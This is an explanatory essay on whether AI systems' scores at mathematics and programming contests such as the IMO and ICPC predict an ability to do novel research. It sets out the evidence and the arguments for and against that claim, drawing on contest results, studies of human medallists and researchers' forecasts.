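# Does success at mathematics and programming contests predict an AI system's ability to do novel research?

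## What contests test, what research involves, and what "predict" means

Mathematics and programming contests are timed exams in which students solve problems that other people have written and already solved. AI companies use the hardest of these contests as public tests of their systems. In July 2025, two companies reported gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best-known contest for school students. In 2026, AI systems produced results on mathematical questions that nobody had answered before. People disagree about whether the IMO scores were good evidence that AI systems would produce such results, and about whether the scores are evidence of ability in other kinds of research. Some think contest success is a sign of research ability, some think it has little bearing on research, and others think contests test only part of what research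 involves.

Most of the systems in this dispute are language models, programs that can write because they have learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with an agreed scoring method.

### How the contests work

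The IMO began in 1959, and more than 100 countries now send teams of up to six students. Contestants work alone on three problems a day for two consecutive days, with four and a half hours each day. IMO's *Regulations* (2025) allow them only writing and drawing instruments. Each solution earns a whole number of marks from 0 to 7, so the maximum is 42. Epoch AI (2025), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that a correct answer without a proof gets at most one mark, even where the problem asks for a number.

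A country's own leaders and coordinators from the host each assess a contestant's script against a marking scheme that the jury of team leaders has approved. The two sides then meet to agree on a mark, and they refer any dispute they cannot settle to the jury.

Every country except the host may propose up to six IMO problems and must include solutions. The regulations also ask that proposals stay within pre-university mathematics and not have been used in any other competition. An IMO problem is therefore new to the contestants, although its proposers have had a solution for months. Each day's problems usually run from easy to hard, and Epoch AI observes that the last one sometimes defeats professional mathematicians. It says the hard problems differ from the others because solvers must derive general truths about the objects in the problem, come up with something new, and carry a solution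 through many steps.

Roughly the top 8 percent of contestants get a gold medal, so the cutoff depends on the difficulty of the paper and the strength of the field. It was 35 marks in 2025, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), a Romanian news report, and 29 in 2026. British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) shows that one British student won gold that year with four complete solutions and a single mark on a fifth problem.

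Programming contests ask for a working program instead of a proof. In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), three university students share one computer for five hours and usually face ten to thirteen problems. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is for school students, who work alone over two days and can earn partial credit. Codeforces, a website, runs shorter contests throughout the year and rates each entrant. In all of them, a computer runs each program on tests that the entrant cannot see, and the program fails a test if its output is wrong or it exceeds a time or memory limit.

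Much of the difficulty of a programming contest problem comes from its limits. Suppose a problem gives a program two seconds to find the two closest numbers in a list of 200,000. A program that compares every number with every other needs about 20 billion comparisons and runs out of time. A program that sorts the list first needs only a few million, because the closest pair must then be neighbours. Tests give a quick verdict on the program, but this is weaker than a proof because a faulty program passes if no test exposes the fault.

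Mathematics and programming contests set the same kind of task. Each problem has a fixed statement, and marking takes minutes or days. The setters know that a well-prepared student can solve the problem in hours with a limited set of techniques. Knowing that a solution exists helps contestants. After three pages of ugly algebra, a contestant can infer that there is probably a better route, whereas a mathematician working on an open problem, one with no answer in the published literature, cannot.

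### AI systems at the contests

In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six IMO problems, scoring 28 marks and reaching silver-medal standard. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics that lets a computer check every step of a proof. People first had to translate the questions from ordinary language into formal languages, as TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* explains, and the solutions took two to three days.

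A year later OpenAI and Google each reported 35 marks, for five complete solutions, and neither needed the translation. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced the announcement by OpenAI's Alexander Wei. The model worked in two sessions of 4.5 hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof and had to agree on the score.

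The organisers confirmed Google's result but not OpenAI's. They first coordinated officially with AI developers in 2025, according to The Express Tribune, and Google DeepMind (2025) reported that IMO coordinators marked its solutions by the same criteria they used for students. OpenAI's score came from markers it had chosen itself.

Official marking covered only the written solutions. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computing, any human involvement and whether the results could be reproduced. The mathematician Emily Riehl quotes him in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* and adds that models often write several solutions and submit the one they grade highest. She compares this to several students working separately and handing in only their best script. A marker at the event is harsher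 in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, recalling that company representatives walked around the closing party with laptops and asked coordinators to assess solutions on the spot, without the discussion between markers that keeps the students' scores consistent.

In September 2025, OpenAI reported that its models had solved all 12 problems within the five hours at the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest, and Google reported solving 10. The best student team solved 11. OpenAI said it submitted its programs to the contest's own judge, in a track separate from the students' ranking. Some AI companies were also invited to compete on site at that year's IOI. According to IOI's *IC 2025 Jul minutes* (2025), a committee member responded by warning about the backlash the IMO had faced over its dealings with such companies.

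Scores kept rising between Olympiads. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that the January 2026 version of its Deep Think model clearly beat the gold-medal version of July 2025 on Olympiad-level problems, where human experts graded the answers. The newer version peaked at about 90 percent, and both versions scored higher with more computation per problem.

The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu claimed full marks for their AI systems at the 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai. Seven of the 666 human contestants earned full marks, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). The companies received the problems after the students had finished. Xiaohongshu said that the organisers marked its solutions and that the rules forbade human intervention. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) reports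 that this ruled out hints, edits and a human choice among several solutions. Under such a rule, a system could still write many solutions and pick one itself, and neither company gave enough detail to show how many attempts its system made.

The organisers' support for the 2026 scores is less clear than it was for Google's in 2025. Jurnalul reports that Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's solutions went through the official marking process. But IMO (2026) covered the contest's opening and closing ceremony that July without an item on AI scores, so the public evidence of confirmation comes from company statements and press reports. Four more perfect scores, for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, are best treated as unofficial. An investor, Deedy Das, gave those models the problems himself, and Jurnalul reports that AI agents built on Claude, Anthropic's own model, marked the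 solutions.

### What research involves

In research, nobody prepares the question. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a convenient example because its stages are easy to tell apart. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote the claim around 1637, and for three centuries mathematicians chose to work on it without knowing whether it was true or could be proved.

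Choosing a question is the first stage of research, and conjecturing often comes next. In the 1950s Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura, who were not thinking about Fermat's Last Theorem, suspected that every elliptic curve (the solutions of a certain kind of cubic equation) has a matching modular form (a function with an unusual amount of symmetry). The stage of finding tools came in the 1980s, when Gerhard Frey noticed that a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would produce an elliptic curve too strange to have a matching modular form, and Ken Ribet proved him right. Andrew Wiles then spent seven years proving enough of the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture to settle the theorem.

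Checking took more than another year. Wiles announced his proof in 1993, a referee's questions exposed a gap, and Wiles closed it in 1994 with help from Richard Taylor. The last stage is judging importance, and many mathematicians value the link between elliptic curves and modular forms more than the answer to the original question about Fermat's equation. The stages rarely happen in order, since a failed check sends the researcher back to look for new tools. In the laboratory sciences, an experiment takes the place of the proof, and checking means repeating the experiment, which can take as much effort as the original work.

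Novel research adds a result, a method or a question that was not known before. These three kinds of contribution serve as levels of novelty.

- **A new result** settles something with methods that already exist. Dirichlet and Legendre proved the case n = 5 of Fermat's theorem in 1825 by an argument of the type that Fermat himself had used for n = 4.
- **A new method** is a technique that others can apply elsewhere. Wiles's way of matching elliptic curves with modular forms was one, and four mathematicians extended it to prove the whole Taniyama–Shimura conjecture by 2001.
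- **A new question or theory** changes what people work on, as the conjecture itself did.

The grades describe the kind of contribution, not its worth. A result that uses only old methods can be very important, and many new methods are never used again. A contest solution can also contain an unexpected idea, and the IMO's rules allow a special prize for an outstanding solution, but the setters already knew the fact it proves.

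### Three senses of "predict"

The claim that contest success predicts research ability can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest sense is **ranking**, meaning that systems with higher contest scores do better research. Testing this requires several systems, each with a contest score and some measure of its research. The usual statistic is a rank correlation. When there are no ties, it is ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a system's two ranks and n is the number of systems. The result is 1 when the rankings agree completely, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. This works only if the scores differ. If the six perfect scores of 2026 are all genuine, the Olympiad can no longer rank those six systems. The systems should also date from about the same time, because newer ones tend to be better at nearly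 everything, so a sample that spans several years would show a high correlation between almost any two skills.

Evidence about people often starts with successful researchers and checks how they did in contests. Epoch AI notes that at least a third of Fields medallists won IMO medals, and two of the four 2026 medallists had won IMO gold. To predict research success from contest results, we need to know what share of IMO medallists later do important research, and how that compares with the share among equally keen students who never competed.

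**Lead** is the claim that gains in contests come before gains in research. It could hold even if contest scores were useless for comparing two systems from the same year. The evidence for it would be dated records of both abilities, with thresholds fixed in advance, showing a similar delay in several companies or several fields. A single sequence, gold-level scores in 2025 and results on open problems in 2026, is weak evidence, because when AI systems are improving at most tasks, they will usually succeed at the easier task first. The length of the delay is also uncertain, because a company can announce a contest score within days, while experts may need months to check a new proof.

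The strongest claim is that training on contest problems **causes** research ability to improve. Only an experiment can test this properly. A developer would train one copy of a model on contest problems and another for equally long on something else, then compare them on research tasks. Comparing finished systems is a poor substitute, since any two differ in size, data and much else.

OpenAI's account of its 2025 model shows why the causal sense of "predict" must be kept separate from the other two. Wei credited general-purpose training methods, and his colleague Noam Brown wrote that the model was not specific to the IMO. If they are right, the same general training may have raised both contest scores and research ability. Contest scores could then rank systems correctly by research ability and rise before it does, even though extra practice on contest problems would add nothing to research.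 The reverse is also possible. If every company gave its models the same effective contest training, that training could build research ability in all of them, but their scores would be bunched at the maximum and could not be used to rank them.

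## The case that contest success signals research ability

OpenAI's researchers made this case on the day they announced their 2025 Olympiad score. Alexander Wei wrote that Olympiad problems demand "a new level of sustained creative thinking", and Noam Brown thought AI was close to contributing substantially to scientific discovery. Others had made similar arguments years earlier, when they bet on whether an AI system would win gold.

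The argument has four premises. Hard contest problems require the same skills as research. A research problem is much like a contest problem that takes longer. OpenAI's model reached its score by general methods, so its ability should extend beyond Olympiads. And among people, strong contestants tend to become strong researchers.

### Search, proof and self-checking

Contestants work on hard Olympiad problems in some of the same ways that mathematicians work on open problems. They don't know at the start which approach will work, so they try small cases and follow an idea until it fails, then try another. Once they have an answer, they must prove it without gaps and find their own mistakes, because nobody will point them out before the marking.

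The pseudonymous blogger azsantosk (2023), in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, based the case mainly on search, meaning how much further thought improves on a first guess, as distinct from intuition, the quality of the first guess itself. In azsantosk's view, the models of 2023 had decent intuition but searched badly, because they wrote out one complete attempt and, if it failed, started again from nothing. A gold medal would be a sign that somebody had found a better way to search, and the same method should work on other tasks where someone can check the answer. azsantosk expected that people would have no fundamental advantage left once machines beat them at mathematics.

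A game designer who had once been good at maths contests replied that the gap in difficulty between contests and good game design was far larger for language models than for people. azsantosk answered that judging a design takes mostly common sense and reasoning, and that a good one can then be found by search. Their disagreement is about checking, since search helps only if something can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

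The 2025 model gave no solution to Problem 6, and Wei said it had recognised that it lacked a correct one. This is some evidence that the model could judge its own proofs, though it is only one developer's remark about one problem. That ability would be valuable in research, where a confident false proof can waste months of other people's time.

Researchers must also check whether a question is sound, which IMO contestants rarely need to do because the jury removes faulty questions before any student sees them. *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill directly. Alongside research-level questions with known answers, it includes 99 questions that contain a contradiction, lack a necessary assumption or have no single answer. A model scored on these only if it diagnosed the flaw. Averaged over three tries, GPT-5 scored 43 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 41 percent, and GLM-5, the best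 model in the study, 49 percent. None of these was the experimental model that OpenAI entered for the Olympiad, and newer models may do better. Still, a model that can find errors in its own proofs can evidently miss flaws in the question.

### Wei's ladder of solving times

To show how far AI had come, Wei listed four mathematics tests in order of how long a top human needs for one problem, which increases about tenfold from each test to the next. GSM8K is a set of school word problems, MATH is a set of harder ones, and the AIME is an American contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The last three rows of the table extend his list, with a working month taken as 20 eight-hour days.

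| Task | Minutes for a strong human | Tenfold steps beyond the Olympiad |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K problem | 0.1 | −3 |
| MATH problem | 1 | −2 |
| AIME problem | 10 | −1 |
| Olympiad problem | 100 | 0 |
| Two days' work | about 1,000 | 1 |
| A month's work | 9,600 | about 2 |
| Wiles's seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem | about 800,000 | about 4 |

The number of steps is log₁₀(T/100), where T is the time in minutes. For a month this is log₁₀ 96, or 1.98. Wei gave no dates for the three steps AI systems had already climbed, so the list alone is not enough to estimate how long the next two will take, even though two more may not seem many.

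Other people who knew both contests and research had made similar estimates. In the discussion under azsantosk's post, a former member of South Korea's IMO team put a typical research problem at 100 times an Olympiad problem and the hardest at 10,000 times. Another commenter, apparently the AI researcher Paul Christiano, put the hardest at only 100 to 1,000 times. Wiles's proof is at about 8,000 times, closer to the first commenter's estimate for the hardest problems.

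These figures are useful only if research is hard because it is long. One reason to think so is that errors accumulate. Suppose a piece of work consists of ten-minute steps, one wrong step ruins it, and errors are independent. A system that solves five out of six 100-minute problems then gets each step right with probability (5/6)^(1/10), or about 98.2 percent. A month's work has 960 such steps, and the chance of getting all of them right is less than one in ten million. If the system also catches and repairs 99 of every 100 errors, the chance rises to about 84 percent. In this simple model, whether a system that can solve Olympiad problems can also complete a month's research depends almost entirely on how well it catches and repairs its own errors.

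The Olympiad results give a reason for doubt. The rules allow an average of 90 minutes per problem, yet OpenAI's and Google's systems both solved Problems 1 to 5 and failed on Problem 6. Problem 6 differed from the others in the idea it needed, which the time allowed does not measure.

The time people need to solve a research problem can also exaggerate how hard it is for a machine. One commenter under azsantosk's post observed that in some areas of mathematics, research problems are easier than the harder Olympiad problems for anyone who knows enough earlier results. People take a long time over them because learning those results is slow, whereas a language model has already been trained on much of that literature. Consistent with this, the mathematician Daniel Litt judged in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that the open problems AI had helped to settle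 by then were about as hard as a middling or easy Olympiad problem. Some open problems are therefore within reach of systems that can already solve Olympiad problems of that difficulty.

Every task on Wei's list also gives the solver a fixed problem. A researcher may spend two weeks of a month deciding what to prove, and giving a contestant more time on a set problem does not test that skill. The list is therefore a reasonable guide to performance on longer problems of the same kind, but a poor guide to research in which the question keeps changing.

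### Why general methods would matter

Brown claimed that the 2025 model was not specific to the IMO. In contrast, earlier AI systems for Go, poker and Diplomacy each took years to develop and could do little besides play one game.

This premise carries much of the argument, because the value of a signal depends on how easily something else could have produced it. Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds:

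odds of research ability after a gold = odds before × P(gold | research ability) / P(gold | no research ability)

How strongly a gold medal signals research ability depends on how likely a system without that ability is to win one. In a hypothetical example, an observer gives a system a 20 percent chance of being able to do research (odds of 1 to 4) and thinks a system with that ability would win gold 80 percent of the time. If a system without it would still win 40 percent of the time because it was trained for Olympiads, the gold doubles the odds, and the observer's estimate should rise to 33 percent. If a system without it would win only 10 percent of the time, the gold multiplies the odds by 8, and the estimate should rise to 67 percent.

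OpenAI's account favours the larger update, with some qualifications. Wei had two general methods in mind. One was reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The other was letting the model compute for longer before it answers. But Brown later explained that the preceding months of work on general reasoning had included collecting high-quality mathematical data and training on it. So the model may have been trained with general methods but practised much of the time on mathematics.

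Google described doing more to prepare its system for the contest. It trained the system on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, gave it a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and added general tips on Olympiad problems to its instructions. The two systems got the same score, so the results don't show which had the more general ability.

Brown also said that OpenAI's new techniques made models better at tasks whose results are hard to verify, and pointed out that experts need hours to grade an Olympiad proof. If he is right, the techniques should help with research, where results are often even harder to verify. Sceptical readers replied that proofs are relatively easy to verify because mathematicians agree on what makes one correct, and they wanted to see results in a field without such a standard. OpenAI published too little about its methods for outsiders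 to settle this disagreement. Whether contest practice itself improves other abilities is a separate question.

### Olympiad contestants who became mathematicians

The evidence about people is more systematic. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced all 4,710 people who competed at the IMO between 1981 and 2000, including the many who never did research.

The two economists recorded six outcomes: a doctorate in mathematics, a doctorate from one of the ten top-ranked departments, publications, citations, an invitation to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians, and a Fields Medal. About 22 percent of the contestants earned a mathematics doctorate, 1 percent spoke at the congress, and 0.2 percent won a Fields Medal.

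After adjusting for country and year of competition, Agarwal and Gaule found that each extra point out of 42 went with:

- a 1 percentage point higher chance of a mathematics doctorate
- 2.6 percent more publications and 4.3 percent more citations
- a 0.1 percentage point higher chance of speaking at the congress
- a 0.03 percentage point higher chance of a Fields Medal

The last two figures are small in absolute terms but large relative to how rare the honours are. Scoring 11 points higher, one standard deviation, was associated with a 1.1 percentage point higher chance of a congress invitation, which is about equal to the average contestant's chance of receiving one. Points on the harder problems also predicted later achievement better than points on the easier ones, which fits an argument based on hard problems.

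Agarwal and Gaule then compared medallists who had mathematics PhDs with other mathematics PhDs. Bronze and silver medallists did better on average than graduates of the top ten departments, and gold medallists did better still. The gap was widest for the highest honours: gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win the Fields Medal as graduates of a top-ten department. That ratio is based on very few people, since 0.2 percent of 4,710 is about nine.

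In a later study of school science Olympiads, Agarwal and Gaule found that roughly 2% of IMO gold medallists went on to win a major science prize, 40 times the rate for MIT undergraduates. They have since raised these estimates to 3% and 60 times the MIT rate. By either estimate, the great majority of gold medallists never win such a prize.

This is good evidence for ranking people, even within a group as select as IMO contestants, but it is less clear why the ranking works. Teenagers choose to enter contests, and those who love mathematics may both practise more and stay in the subject, so a high score could partly reflect motivation. Success also brings attention from teachers and universities. Agarwal and Gaule acknowledge that doing well at the IMO might itself advance a career, in which case scores would predict research even if they did not measure talent. An AI system does not choose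 a career or get a better supervisor by winning a medal, so whatever part of the human correlation comes from motivation and mentoring does not carry over to machines.

In the same data, contestants from low-income countries published 34 percent less and received 56 percent fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with equal scores. Weaker universities and the pull of better-paid careers may explain much of this. Agarwal and Gaule also consider whether some contestants trained harder for the IMO and so had less mathematical ability than others with the same score. They do not establish that this happened, and they note that rich countries probably have better training camps. But if teenagers with equal scores can differ in ability because some trained harder, the same is a serious worry for AI systems, which can practice far more.

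One commenter on azsantosk's post thought that even the most studious contestants see only a small fraction of the Olympiad problems ever published, whereas a model could go through all of them and then recognise that a couple of the problems in any new contest closely resemble old ones. azsantosk replied that gold medallists often read dozens of books of such problems, and that a problem resembling an old one still takes plenty of reasoning. Both can be true. A teenager who wins gold after a few years of practice has shown an ability to learn quickly from limited material, which a model with the same score has not. That ability may be what helps later in research.

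Another weakness of the human analogy is that abilities that occur together in people may not occur together in machines. Another commenter thought the history of AI supported this, because skills that seem to need broad intelligence in people have often turned out to be possible without it. Go is the usual example. Epoch AI notes that people and AI systems find problems hard for different reasons. If a contest's problems happen to suit machines, an AI system could win a gold medal that means much less than a student's. The human evidence makes the claim about AI more plausible, but it cannot show how strongly contest success predicts research ability in AI systems.

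### When contestants outscored researchers

Son and colleagues made a more direct comparison by giving part of their benchmark to five teams of five people. Two teams were mathematics undergraduates with strong contest records, one was computer science students with IMO experience, one was mathematics students with lesser contest honours, and one was researchers with doctorates in mathematics or computer science. The teams had a nominal four and a half hours for 79 problems, 30 of them from the hardest part of the benchmark. They could use the internet and mathematical software but not AI.

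The two contest-trained mathematics teams scored higher than the researchers on a test whose questions reach research level. But the researchers were the ones with a record of research, and if they score lower than undergraduates, the test is not ranking people by research ability. The teams' scores are therefore not good evidence that contest success signals research ability.

Son and colleagues agree, attributing the result to a "task-format mismatch" rather than a gap in ability. The time limit favoured people used to finding short routes to an answer, and the range of subjects gave little advantage to a specialist in one of them. The time available supports their explanation. Five people working for 270 minutes have 1,350 minutes between them, or about 17 minutes per problem, compared with 90 at the IMO. Some writers of the hardest problems had spent a day or more on each one.

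Contest honours were also an imperfect guide to the results. The best team had one IMO silver medallist, and it beat a team with two IMO golds and a silver. The computer science students did worse than both, despite having Olympiad credentials that Son and colleagues considered comparable. The researchers took this as a sign that university mathematics had helped as well. But there was only one team of each type, and conditions varied between sessions, so these differences may depend a good deal on how each team organised its work. The winning team divided up the work and its members checked one another's answers, while the team with two golds worked more in parallel.

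Gemini 3 Pro solved 60.8 percent of the same problems, more than the five teams' combined 50.6 percent. The human results show that it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the model was a better researcher than 25 trained people.

### Forecasts that treated a gold as a signal

Before 2025, some forecasters said what they would conclude if an AI system won an Olympiad gold. Their statements are useful because the forecasters could not have adjusted them to fit the result.

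The best-known exchange was between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. In November 2021, Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI reaching IMO gold level by the end of 2025 at 16 percent or more. Christiano's first estimate was below 4 percent. He raised it to 8 percent after looking through ten years of IMO papers, because solving four of the six problems was sometimes enough for gold and an AI might get lucky with an easy paper. He put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem, which he defined as normally Problem 6, at 4 percent.

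In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) wrote that an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution, from 25 percent to about 40 percent. It would also raise his probability of a hard takeoff, a very rapid jump from roughly human-level AI to something far more powerful, from 30 percent to perhaps 50 percent. The first update doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, and the second multiplies them by about 2.3. Christiano considered these fairly significant updates, though neither would make him confident.

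The bet tested his intuition about automated theorem proving, a field he had never worked in, and he thought the bet had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence. A silver or bronze medal would not change his view at all. If an AI won gold in only some of the years from 2022 to 2025 and could not solve the hardest problems, his view would shift in the same direction, but by less. That is close to what happened, since the 2025 systems won gold without solving Problem 6.

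Yudkowsky saw a quick Olympiad win as a sign that AI progress comes in sudden jumps that nobody can predict from past trends. Christiano expected smoother progress, with large economic effects appearing well before the most powerful systems. They disagreed about the pace of progress, and neither offered a gold medal as a measure of how well a system would do research.

They also agreed that one bet could settle little. Christiano calculated that a gold would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit as a forecaster (log₂(16/8) = 1), while no gold would earn Christiano about an eighth of a bit (log₂(92/84)). Before the 2025 contest, Christiano clarified in the comments on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that a gold would count only on that year's problems and only for a system built before them. The market resolved in Yudkowsky's favour that December,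 with Christiano's confirmation.

Both men had been thinking partly of specialised theorem provers. In a comment on Christiano's post, a former jury member of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a contest reputed to be harder than the IMO, pointed out that five of the six problems in 2015 were of types that a dedicated program might solve. Such a program could score 35 marks without anything like the ability needed for the sixth problem. The 2025 systems were language models instead, so their gold is somewhat stronger evidence of research ability than the gold the forecasters had imagined.

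azsantosk's $500 bet, made in May 2023 with Michael Vassar, had a more direct link to general ability. If AI had not even come close to gold by 2026, azsantosk would have concluded that superintelligence was further off and that better search, more than larger models, was what developers lacked. One reply accepted that AI would soon master mathematics but denied that this would indicate much, because computers can check proofs and so a system can practise without limit. On that view, success in mathematics comes early for a reason that does not apply to most research.

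The commenter who was apparently Christiano took a position between these two. He thought the Olympiad was significantly easier than the work of a productive scientist, but not very far from it. He thought closing the gap to research that could transform the economy might take 1,000 to 10,000 times more computing power or equally large gains in efficiency. It might also take a new effort to build training data and feedback for each kind of research, because research tasks lack the large stock of past problems with known solutions that Olympiad training could draw on.

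## The case that contest success says little about research

On the day OpenAI announced its 2025 IMO score, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, wrote on a forum for Lean users that he did not expect machines that solve IMO problems to be useful to researchers. He had an IMO gold medal when he arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate, but was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". Several people argued with him in the thread, Jiang's *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025).

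Buzzard's medal did not mean that he could do research that year, but anyone who took it as a sign that he would eventually do research would have been right, because he became a research mathematician. He had no opinion on whether AI systems would make the same progress, which he called a big open question.

Emily Riehl recalled in Scientific American in August 2025 that she had not been selected for the American IMO team but became a mathematics professor anyway. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025) that many leading mathematicians did not do well in contests, and that many top scorers became competent but unremarkable mathematicians. They thought the skills tested by the IMO were sometimes useful in original research but far from the most important ones.

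All of this is compatible with Agarwal and Gaule's finding that higher scorers do better on average, since a correlation across thousands of people allows for many exceptions. The sceptics' better arguments are about how contest problems differ from research, and some of these arguments apply to machines much more than others do.

### Knowing that a short solution exists

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, has pointed out that researchers sometimes don't know whether what they are looking for exists (Daily Maverick, *Crossed Wires*, 2026). Contestants know that a fairly short solution exists, which affects how long it makes sense to keep trying.

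Suppose a contestant has ten approaches and is sure that exactly one works. After eight failures, one of the last two must work, so the contestant should carry on. A researcher with ten approaches might start with only a 20 percent chance that any of them works. After the same eight failures, the chance that one of the last two works is (0.2 × 2/10) / (1 − 0.2 × 8/10), or about 5 percent. The researcher may then do better to change the problem or drop it. Contestants face only a small version of this decision, when they choose which problem to leave until later.

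The former South Korean contestant who commented on azsantosk's post made the related point that contestants are told to prove X, whereas researchers have to prove or disprove X. The commenter who was apparently Paul Christiano replied that this makes the task only about twice as hard, because a machine can attempt both at once. That addresses the uncertainty about whether X is true, but both attempts will still fail if X is true and no existing method can prove it.

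AI systems do lose less time to failed attempts than people. A mathematician who picks the wrong problem can lose years. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes AI systems that run many attempts in parallel, with some agents supervising others and abandoning dead ends.

Contest problems always have solutions and research problems may not. This difference mostly counts against using contest scores to rank systems by research ability, because two systems with equal scores could differ greatly in how well they judge when to give up on a problem. Training only on solvable problems could also cause a weakness in research, since it gives a system no practice at recognising unsolvable ones. But the difference doesn't count against the claim that contest success comes before research success. If a guaranteed solution makes contest problems easier, AI systems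 should succeed at them first.

### Who asks the question

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, published *The Einstein AI model* in March 2025, before the gold medals. Wolf had been an excellent student, partly because he could see where a teacher was heading and predict the exam questions. As a doctoral student, he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher whose only new ideas were useless variations on what was already in books. He concluded that great discoverers differ in kind from good students because they ask questions that go against what everyone has learned.

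One of Wolf's examples is CRISPR, which biologists had regarded for about 25 years as part of the immune system of bacteria before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. Wolf also criticized research benchmarks because the people who write their questions already know the answers. He expected AI systems to produce an unusually elegant proof soon, but said he would not count it as a breakthrough like CRISPR gene editing. In his view, a brilliant move in Go still solves a problem defined by the rules, and the equivalent of such a breakthrough would be inventing the game. He repeated the argument that June, according to Fortune (2025).

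Wolf's standard is so high that nearly every working scientist would fail it too, since he puts the number of such breakthroughs at one or two a year. His own career is also weak evidence about contests, because school exams reward predictable work more than the IMO does.

Mathematicians make a more modest version of the argument. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, interviewed in The Indian Express (*These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*, 2026), said that the key step in modern research is often to identify the big motivating question. But much research consists of answering questions that somebody else has chosen. Doctoral students often start on a problem from their supervisor, and Paul Erdős left others more than 1,000 unsolved problems. In the same interview, Lauren Williams of Harvard described how mathematicians break a big question into smaller ones and solve those. A system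 that can only solve the smaller questions still contributes to research that a person has planned.

Andy Jiang, who started the forum thread, told Buzzard that he would find an IMO-level system useful because some of his own difficulties in research came down to a self-contained question of about that level. But another user, Joseph Myers, noted that a mathematician who needs a lemma, a small result for use in a larger proof, often has only a vague idea of what the lemma should be. The mathematician then adjusts both the lemma and the larger proof until the lemma can be proved and is enough for the proof. IMO problems never change in this way, so even small research questions can require something that contests leave out.

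The gap may matter more as AI systems get better at solving problems. In September 2026, Tao warned that people were using up good open problems like a non-renewable resource (quoted in Willison, 2026). If he is right, new questions will become scarcer than the ability to answer them.

The objection is that contest scores cannot rank AI systems by the quality of the questions they ask. This could remain true no matter how many of other people's questions the systems answer.

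### Learning old methods and finding new ones

Riehl compared the nine hours of an Olympiad with the nine years that a research problem can take, and added that acquiring the right expertise can now take more than a lifetime. In July 2025, Daniel Litt similarly compared 1.5 hours per contest problem with months or years for research (quoted in Willison, 2025). He suspected that AI systems would struggle with long-term planning, consistency and keeping a large amount of material in view, but acknowledged that developers might already have solved some of these problems.

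Wei used the same facts when he ranked problems by solving time. He presented the extra time research takes as a gap that AI systems were closing step by step. Buzzard thought that much of that time went into gaining a deep understanding of modern research ideas, which contests do not require, since high-school techniques are enough for the IMO.

Reading the literature is a smaller obstacle for a language model, which has already been trained on much of it. But Riehl's informal tests suggest that this training is not enough. The models she tried were usually right on standard topics and subtly wrong on the newest ones. In her field, every one of them wrongly applied a fact about ordinary categories (systems of objects and the maps between them) to a more complicated, infinite-dimensional kind.

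Justin Asher, another forum user, argued that when people cannot do something, it is usually because they have not taken the time to study it. Buzzard replied that when experts cannot solve a problem in their own area, it is usually because they know the existing techniques and can see that these are too weak. A machine trained on all human knowledge might then be no better off than the expert. In July 2025 he had seen no evidence of a machine making progress in that situation. Buzzard's argument is much better, because reading faster does not help if the method is not in the literature.

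Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, similarly said that he had seen no plausible example of a language model "coming up with a genuinely new idea and/or concept". He was replying to a high school student who worried that AI would soon make mathematicians useless, The Indian Express reported in February 2026. He mentioned the exchange while discussing First Proof, a test he co-wrote that draws its questions from its authors' unpublished research. The models sometimes impressed him by stringing together known arguments with a few calculations in between, but they tended to give a lot of detail on the easy steps and very little on the crucial ones.

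Hairer also said that models had become quite good at solving made-up problems. Contest problems are made up too, so if he was right, a system could do very well in contests by combining known arguments. That would hold even if later systems did have new ideas. Whether they have is a separate dispute. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026 is an important case in that dispute, because Tao had said in March 2026 that such a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas.

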